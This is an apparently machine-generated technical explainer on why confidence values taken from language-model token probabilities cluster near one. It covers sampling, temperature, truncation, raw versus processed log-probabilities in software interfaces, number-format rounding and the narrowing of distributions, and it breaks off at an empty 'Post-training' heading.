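# Confidence Values from Sampled Language Model Outputs: Why They Cluster Near One and How to Calibrate Them

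## What is a confidence value, and where does it come from?

A confidence value is a number, usually between zero and one, that estimates how likely a language model's output is to be right. A program can use it to send low-scoring outputs to a human for review, or to withhold them. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) mentions both uses. A programmer who sees a low value beside a suggested bug fix may decide to write the fix by hand. The easiest way to get these values is to save the probabilities that a language model already computes for each piece of text it produces. Most of these probabilities are close to one, even when the model picks its words partly at random and even when many of its answers are wrong.

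### From scores to a chosen token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words. Common English words often take one token. German words tend to take more. In the textbook's example, "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content) take three tokens each. To generate text, the model's software picks one token, adds it to the text so far (the prefix), computes a new set of probabilities and repeats. Each probability therefore applies to one token following one particular prefix.

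The network's direct output is a list of logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose the prefix is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can follow: Canberra with a logit of 1.95, Sydney with 0.69 and Melbourne with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

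Logits are divided by the temperature, so a temperature below one widens the gaps between them and a temperature above one narrows them. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for four tokens with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The most likely token has a probability of 0.44 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.1. At T = 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. The model's original logits and the order of the tokens are the same at every temperature. A probability of 0.95 can therefore reflect a temperature the user chose, so it matters whether a recorded value is a raw probability (T = 1, with no token removed) or a processed one, taken after the decoder's settings have been applied.

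The decoding method determines how a token is chosen from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so after the prefix above it writes Canberra every time. The most likely token need not have a high probability. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) gives the example of a three-way choice in which the model assigns 40% to one option and 30% to each of the others. Greedy decoding returns the 40% option on every run, and the text doesn't show how close the choice was.

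Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the Australian example, the model produces Canberra in about seven runs out of ten, Sydney in two and Melbourne in one. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common method for large models, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Unrestricted sampling can produce strange sentences, because the tail of the distribution contains so many odd tokens that one is drawn fairly often, even though each is improbable.

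Decoders therefore often exclude the least likely tokens, which is called truncation. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture lists both as standard forms of truncation. After truncation, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) writes out this step for truncation rules in general.

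Token probabilities are easy to get when the vendor allows it. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) describes the usual method, in which an interface returns the natural logarithm of each token's probability and the researcher exponentiates it. For example, a returned value of −0.357 means a probability of 0.7. When that paper appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so outsiders had to group all other tokens together. The returned value may or may not reflect the temperature. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface and the open-source program vLLM typically report raw probabilities, regardless of the temperature used to choose the token.

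### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

Sampled-token probability is the probability the model assigned to the token that was drawn. For example, if the model assigns Sydney a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of Australia is" and Sydney is drawn, the sampled-token probability is 0.2.

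Top-token probability is the probability of the most likely token at that position, whether or not the model sampled it. In the same run, it is 0.7, the probability of Canberra, even though that word does not appear in the finished text. Li and colleagues define confidence this way. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses a variant in which models rate videos from 1 to 5, and confidence is the most likely digit's share of the total probability on those five digits.

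Greedy decoding always chooses the top token, so the sampled-token and top-token values are the same. Under sampling they can differ, and when they do, the sampled-token value is lower. After the same prefix, a sampled token therefore never has a higher raw probability than the token greedy decoding would choose. This order is not guaranteed across whole texts, because once the two methods choose different tokens, their prefixes differ and either method's later values can be higher.

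Some measures use the entire distribution at a position, and *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) explicitly distinguishes them from those that don't. The best known is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 0.80. Entropy measures uncertainty, so low entropy corresponds to high confidence.

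An answer or a reasoning step usually has many tokens, so a third sense of confidence is a single score that combines their probabilities. There are several reasonable ways to compute it, and they can give different values. Say the model writes Canberra at 0.7 and then a full stop at 0.9. The product, 0.63, is the probability of the two-token sequence. Products shrink as texts grow, so researchers mostly take a mean. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) considers the arithmetic mean (0.80 here) and the geometric mean (0.79), and prefers the geometric mean because it keeps its link to the probability of the sequence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) applies the geometric mean to the reasoning and the answer together. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code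 Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests using only the lowest value, here 0.7, on the theory that one bad token can ruin a piece of code.

To measure answer consistency, a researcher asks the same question many times with sampling switched on and calculates the share of runs whose answers have the same meaning. A thousand runs of the Australian question would give Canberra about 700 times, so its consistency is about 0.7. This matches the token's probability only because the answer is one token long and has one spelling. A longer answer can be worded in many ways, so the share of runs that agree in meaning can be far larger than the probability of any one wording. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* used a similar measure, the share of nine sampled solutions that reached the correct answer. Calculating that share requires knowing the correct answer beforehand.

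The common classification is coarser. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts training-free methods into probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized confidence, which puts single-token values and many-token scores in the same category. Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is ("90%"). It is a fifth kind, included here only for comparison. Some methods fit more than one category. In P(True), for example, the researcher asks the model to judge its own answer and then reads the probability of the token that stands for "correct".

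However it is computed, a token-based score depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the context in which they measured its probability, across five models and four question-answering datasets. The scores averaged 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them.

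### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence value can be good in two easily confused ways. One is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a value of 0.8 are correct. Lin and colleagues define the ideal as a match at every level of confidence, and acknowledge that a finite test set can only approximate it. Virk and colleagues use weather forecasts to explain why calibration is useful. Someone with a calibrated forecast can wear a hat at a 10% chance of rain, carry an umbrella at 50% and take the bus at 80%.

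Discrimination is how well a confidence value ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative confidence values give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Four answers are enough to pull the two properties apart:

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
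|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Score A is calibrated, since half of the answers at 0.50 are correct, but it does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Virk and colleagues give the same case with a forecaster in a dry city who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The forecast is right on average but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Score B has an AUROC of 1, because both correct answers rank above both incorrect ones, but it is poorly calibrated. Its values average 0.985 although only half of the answers are correct, and none of the answers at 0.98 is correct.

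Token-based values often look like Score B, falling in a narrow band near the top, with any information they hold in small differences. They also need not be probabilities of being correct. Kim and Kang point out that AUROC uses only the order of the scores, whereas expected calibration error, the standard summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy, treats each score as a probability of being correct.

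Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibrated". Flores and colleagues use it for a score that correlates positively with output quality, which they test with a rank correlation. Score B is well calibrated in that sense, but under the definition above it has good discrimination and very poor calibration. Interpreting a paper's claim of "improved calibration" therefore requires checking how the paper measured it.

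### Most values lie near one

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, reason through problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, sampling at T = 1. They computed the entropy at more than a million token positions, and it was below 0.01 at 50.64% of them. At an entropy that low, the likeliest token has a probability above 0.998. Sampling almost always picks that token, so in about half of the text, nearly all the recorded values are practically one. Only a fifth of the positions had an entropy above 0.672. The Australian example, at 0.80, would be among them.

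Other studies found distributions of the same shape. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) pooled reasoning traces on three sets of mathematics problems and found that the distribution of token entropy peaked near zero across seven models. Li and colleagues sorted positions into ten bins by top-token probability. The bin from 0.9 to 1.0 held the most positions, and its share was greater in larger models. How much a model reasons before answering also seems to affect the probabilities of single answer tokens. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, the probabilities were more spread out across the rating scale when the models did little or no reasoning first.

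Token probabilities cluster near one even under greedy decoding, so the clustering does not require random sampling. Lin and colleagues had 14 models revise code with greedy decoding and measured the skewness of the token probabilities, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and strongly negative when most values are high and a few are far lower. Median skewness ranged from −7.7 to −3.1 across models and tasks. If anything, sampling should loosen the cluster slightly, since it sometimes picks less likely tokens.

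The values also don't track success in any obvious way. On the program-repair benchmark in the same experiments, between 13.6% and 40.5% of the revisions, depending on the model, matched the reference fix exactly, though exact matching misses correct fixes that are written differently. On a benchmark of security flaws, where a code-analysis tool judged the revisions, 40.2% to 72.9% passed, still well below what token probabilities near one would suggest if read as chances of success. But a token's probability applies only to that token, so a value of 0.99 for the closing bracket of an equation can be accurate even in a solution that went wrong ten lines earlier.

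## How do random sampling and decoder settings raise the recorded values?

A sampler picks probable tokens more often than improbable ones, so the raw values it records are higher, on average, than those of the typical token it could have picked. They are never higher than the value greedy decoding would record after the same prefix. Decoder settings can increase the recorded values further. A low temperature or a truncation rule raises the probabilities of the most probable tokens, and some software reports these raised probabilities instead of the model's own.

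### Size bias

Statisticians call the first effect size bias. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) uses the 217,826 words of *Moby Dick* as one of its datasets, and the novel illustrates the effect well. Someone who picks at random from a list of the book's distinct words will probably get a rare one, but someone who puts a finger on a random spot in the text will probably land on a common word, because common words take up more of the pages. A sampler favors likely tokens in the same way, because it chooses each token in proportion to its probability.

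The algebra is short. The sampler draws token i with probability p_i, and whenever it does, the recorded value is also p_i. Multiplying each value by the chance of recording it and adding up gives the mean:

mean recorded value = Σ p_i × p_i = Σ p_i²

In the Australian example from the previous section, the model assigns 0.7 to Canberra, 0.2 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne. The average over the three options is 0.33, as for any three probabilities that add up to one. In a thousand sampled runs, about 700 record 0.7, 200 record 0.2 and 100 record 0.1, so the mean recorded value is about 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. Greedy decoding always picks Canberra, so it records 0.7 every time.

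The gap between 0.33 and 0.54 depends on how unequal the options' probabilities are. It equals the number of options times the variance of their probabilities, here 3 × 0.069, or about 0.21. If the three cities were equally likely, the gap would be zero, because the sampler would record 0.33 whichever city it picked.

Two bounds hold for any distribution. For the upper one, replace one p_i in each product with the largest probability, p_max. No term gets smaller, so Σ p_i² is at most Σ p_i × p_max, which is just p_max. The lower bound uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied to the recorded values, it gives ln Σ p_i² ≥ Σ p_i ln p_i, and the right-hand side is the entropy H with a minus sign. Together:

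exp(−H) ≤ Σ p_i² ≤ p_max

For the three cities, the inequality is 0.45 ≤ 0.54 ≤ 0.70. All three quantities are equal when every token with nonzero probability is equally likely.

The lower bound, exp(−H), is also the geometric mean of the sampled values. At this position, averaging log-probabilities and then exponentiating gives 0.45, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.54. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for a widely used open-source library, describes exp(−H) as "intuitively the expected next token probability". This is a fair intuition, but the ordinary expected value, Σ p_i², is usually somewhat higher.

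Both means are special cases of a result that Archer and colleagues use to estimate entropy. For any function f, the sum of f(p) over all options equals the average of f(p)/p over size-biased draws. They state it for distributions that are themselves random, but it also holds for a single fixed distribution. Setting f(p) = p² gives the mean above, f(p) = −p ln p gives the entropy, and f(p) = 1 gives the number of options. For example, the average of 1/p over many draws of the three cities is 3. In principle, a researcher could undo size bias by weighting each sampled token by 1/p. This is impractical with a real vocabulary because the weighted average depends on tokens so rare that hardly any run draws them.

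Size bias cannot explain why most recorded values are close to one. Since the mean is at most p_max, sampled raw values can average above 0.9 only at positions where the likeliest token already has a probability above 0.9. At those positions, sampling gives a lower average than greedy decoding. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01. Greedy decoding always records 0.99, while sampling records 0.99 in 99% of runs and 0.01 in the rest, for a mean of about 0.98. A histogram of the sampled values would look nearly the same as the greedy one, with a few very low values added. The low entropies that Wang and colleagues measured suggest that positions where one token has nearly all the probability make up much of the text.

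Top-token probability has no selection effect of this kind, because it is the same whichever token the sampler draws, but it can still be low. In an example on the Hugging Face page, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, uses greedy decoding to continue the words "Today is" with "the day when we can". The five tokens have probabilities of 24%, 7%, 13%, 16% and 8%. Each was the most likely token at its position, but its probability was low because the distribution was so flat.

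### Temperature and truncation

Setting the temperature to 0.5 doubles every logit, which is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne become 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019.

This makes the sampler pick Canberra in about 91% of runs instead of 70%, and it raises the probability attached to Canberra from 0.70 to 0.907. If the software records raw probabilities, the mean rises from 0.54 to 0.65, reflecting only the change in how often each city comes up. If it records processed probabilities, the mean reflects both changes and rises to 0.83.

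Truncation works in a similar way. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps Canberra and Sydney, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.9, and drops Melbourne. Rescaling then raises the two probabilities to 0.778 and 0.222. The mean recorded value is 0.65 if the software records the rescaled probabilities and 0.59 if it records the raw ones.

| Decoder setting | Probabilities used for the draw | Mean processed value | Mean raw value |
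|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.778, 0.222, 0 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.907, 0.074, 0.019 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| T = 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The last column cannot rise above 0.70 under any decoder setting, because an average of raw values cannot exceed the largest of them. Processed values can approach one. At T = 0.1, Canberra's processed probability is 0.999996, although its raw probability is still 0.7. At temperatures above one, processed values instead fall below raw ones.

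In the bottom row, the decoder applies the temperature first, which raises Canberra to 0.907, enough to pass the 0.9 threshold alone. The decoder then discards the other two cities, and Canberra's processed probability becomes exactly one. If the decoder truncated first and applied the temperature afterwards, Sydney would remain with a probability of about 0.08. Two programs with identical settings can therefore report different values if they apply the settings in a different order.

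Under top-p sampling, the processed value is exactly one whenever the model gives the top token a probability of at least p. With p set to 0.9, this includes every position in Li and colleagues' fullest bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, whether the token's original probability was 0.91 or 0.9999.

Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the most likely token ranked first. Min-p is a truncation rule that drops any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's. Repetition penalties can move another token to the top, because they lower the scores of tokens already in the text. A decoder that picks the highest penalized score is no longer greedy in the sense used here, and the token it picks may have a low raw probability.

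Truncation also affects the probability of whole sequences. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, point out that under top-k or top-p sampling, the product of a text's raw token probabilities differs from the probability that the decoder produces that text. They argue that the two are proportional, so the product still ranks texts correctly. However, they are not proportional, because the share of probability that truncation removes varies from prefix to prefix.

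For example, suppose top-k sampling with k = 2 starts from two possible first tokens, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, the next token has a probability of 0.6 and its only rival has 0.4. After B, the next token has 0.5 and five rivals have 0.1 each. The raw products are 0.30 for the text starting with A and 0.25 for the text starting with B. Truncation removes no candidates after A, so the first product stays at 0.30. After B it removes four of the five rivals, and renormalizing raises the next token's probability from 0.5 to 0.83 and the product to 0.42, which makes the second text more likely than the first.

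### What the software returns

Whether a saved value is raw or processed depends on the program, its version and sometimes a single option. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, the older sampler, V0, calculated log-probabilities after applying penalties and temperature, while its replacement, V1, calculates them from the model's original logits. V0 is now fully deprecated, according to the vLLM guide, and V1 users can choose among four modes: raw log-probabilities (the default), processed log-probabilities, raw logits and processed logits. An experiment run at T = 0.5 on V0 can therefore show lower confidence values when rerun on V1, even though the model is the same.

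The meaning of "processed" also changed in August 2025, when the project adopted *[Sampler] Support returning final logprobs* (22quinn, 2025). This change made the processed modes return the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p. The stated reason was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled outputs. The training calculation often needs the probability with which the sampler drew each token, which is the processed value.

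Confusing raw and processed log-probabilities can disturb training. *vLLM V0 to V1* reports that when a training system called PipelineRL was moved to the newer version of vLLM, the average log-probability of its samples shifted. PipelineRL needed processed values but was now receiving raw ones. Switching to processed values removed the obvious shift, but the training curves still differed from the earlier reference run, so the engineers had to look for other causes.

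Comparing greedy and sampled runs in processed mode can mislead confidence research. The sampler code treats any temperature below 0.00001 as greedy decoding, and when every request in a batch is greedy, it calculates the processed values before the temperature step. With no penalties, a greedy run of the Australian example therefore records the raw probability, 0.70. A sampled run records a processed probability, which is 0.83 on average at T = 0.5 and nearly one at T = 0.1. A researcher who compared these runs might wrongly conclude that random sampling makes the model more confident than greedy decoding. In raw mode, the averages are 0.70 for the greedy run, 0.65 at T = 0.5 and 0.70 at T = 0.1.

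In Hugging Face's library, the option output_scores returns processed scores, and output_logits returns unprocessed ones. The developers added output_logits later, and their commit message gives the example of a yes/no question, where a user may want the model's original probabilities for "yes" and "no".

The library recommends compute_transition_scores for retrieving the values of the chosen tokens, and the documentation's example passes it the processed scores. By default, the function does not normalize them. Exponentiating an unnormalized score of 1.95 gives about 7, which cannot be a probability, but exponentiating a negative score gives a number between zero and one that could be mistaken for a probability.

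Users who don't change the decoder settings may still get altered values. If neither the user nor the model's configuration file specifies a top-k value, Hugging Face's library uses 50, so ordinary sampling draws from only the 50 most likely tokens. The configuration file can also set a temperature that replaces the default of 1.0.

A question on Hugging Face's forum, *Questions about outputs.logits*, shows how much this matters in practice. The user had Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, answer "1+1=?" at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9. The model wrote "The answer to 1+1 is 2." The user then calculated the probabilities from both outputs and asked why they differed. The sampler had happened to pick the likeliest token at every position, so the choice of tokens has nothing to do with the difference. These are the four tokens with the lowest raw values:

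| Token | Raw probability | Processed probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6257 | 0.8918 |
| to | 0.6549 | 0.7442 |
| full stop | 0.7974 | 1.0000 |
| + | 0.9868 | 1.0000 |

Across all eleven tokens, processing raises the mean from 0.915 to 0.967 and the product from 0.32 to 0.66. It also reversed the order of the first two tokens: "The" had the lower raw probability but the higher processed one. If "to" had a single alternative with the remaining 0.345, a temperature of 0.6 would give "to" a probability of 0.744, the figure the user saw. The alternatives to "The" must have been more numerous and each less probable, so the low temperature and truncation reduced their combined share more. Processing can therefore change which tokens look least certain, and the processed values can't be calculated from the raw ones without the rest of the distribution.

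### Commercial interfaces

Companies that offer models over the internet decide whether users can see log-probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns raw values, so users who want processed ones have to calculate them. The blog post *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API* explains how. The user divides each log-probability by the temperature, exponentiates, applies the top-p cut-off and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For Canberra at T = 0.5, dividing −0.357 by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 0.49. The same steps give 0.04 for Sydney and 0.01 for Melbourne, and dividing 0.49 by the total of 0.54 gives 0.907. The result is approximate when the interface returns only a short list of tokens, and the error grows at high temperatures, which shift probability to tokens outside the list.

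OpenAI models from GPT-6 onward no longer support log-probabilities or let users set the temperature or top-p, according to AI SDK's *OpenAI*, the documentation of a programming kit for building applications on language models. The kit removes these settings from a request and returns a warning.

The restrictions began earlier. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that most of the GPT-5 series returned: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities only if the user listed them in a separate field of the request. A request for only the top alternatives produced neither an error nor any log-probabilities.

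Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, covering both the chosen token and its top alternatives. Google Cloud's reference documentation notes that the chosen token may not be among those alternatives, as one would expect under sampling. A program records the top-token probability if it saves the first alternative, and the sampled-token probability if it saves the chosen token. Google's newer Interactions interface omits log-probabilities. When a developer reported this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* (LossFunctionary), the reply was that the interface was working as intended.

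*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Qwen, but sampled from DeepSeek at a temperature of 0.7 because greedy decoding did not allow the researchers to extract its log-probabilities. If the returned values already included the effect of temperature, this setting alone would have raised a probability of 0.70 to 0.81 in the three-city example. The effect on this study's results would be small, because the researchers later rescaled the logits with a temperature fitted on 1,000 separate questions, which can correct for the earlier temperature. A study that used the returned values without rescaling them would keep the inflated probabilities.

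### Rounding to one

Some recorded values are exactly one because of rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. Just below one, the numbers it can represent are 1/256 apart. The largest number below one is therefore about 0.9961, and any probability above about 0.998 rounds to one.

| Format | Largest value below 1 | Becomes 1 above about |
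|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.99609 | 0.99805 |
| float16 | 0.99951 | 0.99976 |
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 0.99999997 |

The digits lost to rounding can matter. In bfloat16, probabilities of 0.9981 and 0.99999 both become 1, although the chance of drawing a different token is about 1 in 500 in the first case and 1 in 100,000 in the second. For a text of a thousand tokens, each with a probability of 0.9981, the product of the probabilities is 0.15, but it becomes 1 if each probability is rounded first. A probability rounded to 1 also has infinite log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), a scale that otherwise spreads out probabilities close to one.

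Rounding changes small probabilities much less, because floating-point formats place representable values much closer together near zero. In *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user posted the 20 highest probabilities at one position. The top token had 0.99982, the second 0.00018 and the third about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In bfloat16 the top value would round to 1, and subtracting it from one would give zero, but the second value would still be about 0.00018. Adding up the alternatives' probabilities therefore keeps the small remainder that is lost in the subtraction.

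With access to all the logits, a program can skip the subtraction and compute the log-odds directly:

log-odds of token i = z_i − ln Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j)

Canberra has a logit of 1.95, and the exponentials of the other two logits are 2 and 1. Its log-odds are therefore 1.95 − ln 3, or about 0.85, which matches ln(0.7/0.3). When an interface returns only the top alternatives, their sum is a lower bound on the total for all the other tokens, because tokens outside the list also have some probability.

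The user in the vLLM thread asked why the top token's probability was about 1.0 every time at a temperature of 1. Temperature cannot be the reason, and the ratio of the first two values implies that the top token's logit was about 8.6 higher than the runner-up's. But 17 of the 20 listed probabilities were exactly zero. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, and values small enough to round to zero would be unusual for so many of the leading tokens. Most likely, a truncation rule or a restriction on the allowed output had removed the other tokens before the software calculated the probabilities. Adding up the alternatives' probabilities helps when rounding has turned a value into one, but correcting a one produced by truncation requires the raw logits.

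Saving log-probabilities instead of probabilities also helps. The logarithm of 0.99982 is about −0.00018, which even bfloat16 stores well if the program computes the logarithm before rounding. vLLM computes it in float32. Even in float32, the log-probability becomes exactly zero once the combined probability of the alternative tokens falls below roughly 10⁻⁷, so the sum of their probabilities is more precise at those positions.

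If a network produces its logits in bfloat16, neither converting them to float32 nor any other later step can restore the precision lost to rounding. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and raising one logit by 0.125 raises its token's probability relative to any other token's by about 13%.

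## Why are next-token distributions so concentrated to begin with?

At most positions, the model's unaltered distribution already puts nearly all the probability on one token. Raw token probabilities are therefore high even under greedy decoding, where size bias and decoder settings cannot explain them. Much of this concentration arises because the preceding text nearly determines a large part of any sentence or equation. Distributions also tend to narrow as an output gets longer, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant usually narrows them further.

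### Predictable text

After "The capital of Austral", "ia" is almost the only sensible continuation, so a probability of 0.999 for that token is accurate. Wang and colleagues, who found almost no entropy at half the positions in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, also calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. They compared the 100 tokens with the highest averages to the 100 with the lowest. The low group consists mostly of word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. The high group contains words that link steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". These are averages, so the same word can be nearly certain in one sentence and uncertain in another.

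Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to their total entropy. The tokens that contributed most were again mainly transition words like "Wait" and "But".

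An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the near-certainty at low-entropy positions is mostly justified. They tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using one temperature at positions with an entropy above 0.672, roughly the top fifth, and another everywhere else. Raising the temperature at the low-entropy positions hurt the score much more than raising it at the high-entropy ones, and could make the model write nonsense. This makes sense if the alternatives to "ia" are nearly all wrong, while the alternatives to "however" often lead to another workable line of reasoning.

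Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Most tokens in that text fit familiar structures, and only a few are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the pretraining data.

Distributions are also sharp where they should be flat, so predictable text cannot be the whole explanation. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked models for random digits between 0 and 9. Each digit should have a probability of 0.1, and each of the 1,000 three-digit sequences a probability of 0.001. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, assigned a few sequences probabilities orders of magnitude higher than the rest. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile.

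Their test with US states shows that a model can rank valid answers above invalid ones and still give the valid ones very unequal probabilities. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random state and computed the probability of every valid answer. When the decoder kept only as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, and the temperature was high enough, the model produced valid states with nearly equal frequency. The valid tokens were therefore all at the top of the ranking, but at ordinary temperatures a few of them held most of the probability. Without the cut-off, raising the temperature moved probability to invalid answers before the states became equally likely.

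The random-digit task clearly shows an error in the model's distribution. If a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9, the recorded confidence value correctly describes how often the model will write 7, even though the request doesn't favor 7 over any other digit. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces this sharpness.

### Narrowing as the text grows

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how concentrated a model's distributions are over a whole output. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

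B = exp((H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and H_t is the entropy at position t, averaged over the texts the model might have written up to that point. The branching factor is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It is 1 when one token is certain and 3 when three tokens are equally likely. For Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 2.2. If a text has two equally likely tokens at every fourth position and one certain token everywhere else, its branching factor is about 1.2.

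The branching factor converts directly into the confidence values that researchers record. At a single position, exp(−H) is the geometric mean of the sampled-token probabilities, and the same relation holds over a text, so a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 1/1.2, or 0.83. Yang and colleagues use this relation to estimate the branching factor of long outputs from the probabilities of the sampled tokens alone, because calculating the full entropy at every position takes too much memory. They prove that the average negative log-probability of a sampled text approaches its average entropy as the text gets longer, and in their tests the two were close within a few dozen tokens.

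The reported branching factors were calculated from the processed probabilities after sampling at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9. Positions where the top token has a probability of at least 0.9 therefore count as having no uncertainty, so the true branching factors are somewhat higher than reported. The measure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so comparisons are safest between models that share a vocabulary.

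Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor for every five tokens of output, using 50 samples per prompt. They tested Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on exam questions, news articles, stories and other tasks. In most cases the branching factor fell smoothly as the text went on. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so the decline doesn't require a meaningful topic. They describe the decline as a tendency across many outputs, and the branching factor can still rise from one token to the next.

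To test whether the decline depends on the model's own earlier text, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue from there. The branching factor jumped at the point of substitution and then generally fell again, both in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and in post-trained models, which have had further training such as instruction tuning. The curve for one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was less regular, but its branching factor stayed between 1.1 and 1.4, where sampling noise can change the curve's shape.

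The renewed decline is stronger evidence than the jump. The jump could have happened because the random tokens came from outside the model or because they were nonsense, and a test with coherent text by another writer would help to separate these causes. But the decline after the substitution shows that narrowing can start again from a disrupted prefix once the model continues with its own text.

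Surprising information in a sensible text also raised the branching factor. In one test, the model had to direct a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package down a corridor. The prompt gave the task, the current state, a partial plan and then a message from the environment. In the control message, the robot had reached the corridor and the package was stable. In another, a cart was blocking the corridor and the grip sensor had detected instability. Compared with the control, both this message and one made of random characters raised the branching factor of the next step. The increase was largest in lightly post-trained models and sometimes close to zero in heavily post-trained ones.

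These shifts make it harder to compare confidence values from different parts of an output. A token near the end of a long answer tends to have a higher value than one near the start, even if it is no more likely to be right. A value can also drop because a tool returned an unexpected result, even if the model made no mistake.

The narrowing only partly explains why reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, have such concentrated distributions. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with ordinary Llama-3 assistants at equal output lengths. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every length, including the shortest, so the difference must come partly from how the models were trained.

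### Post-training

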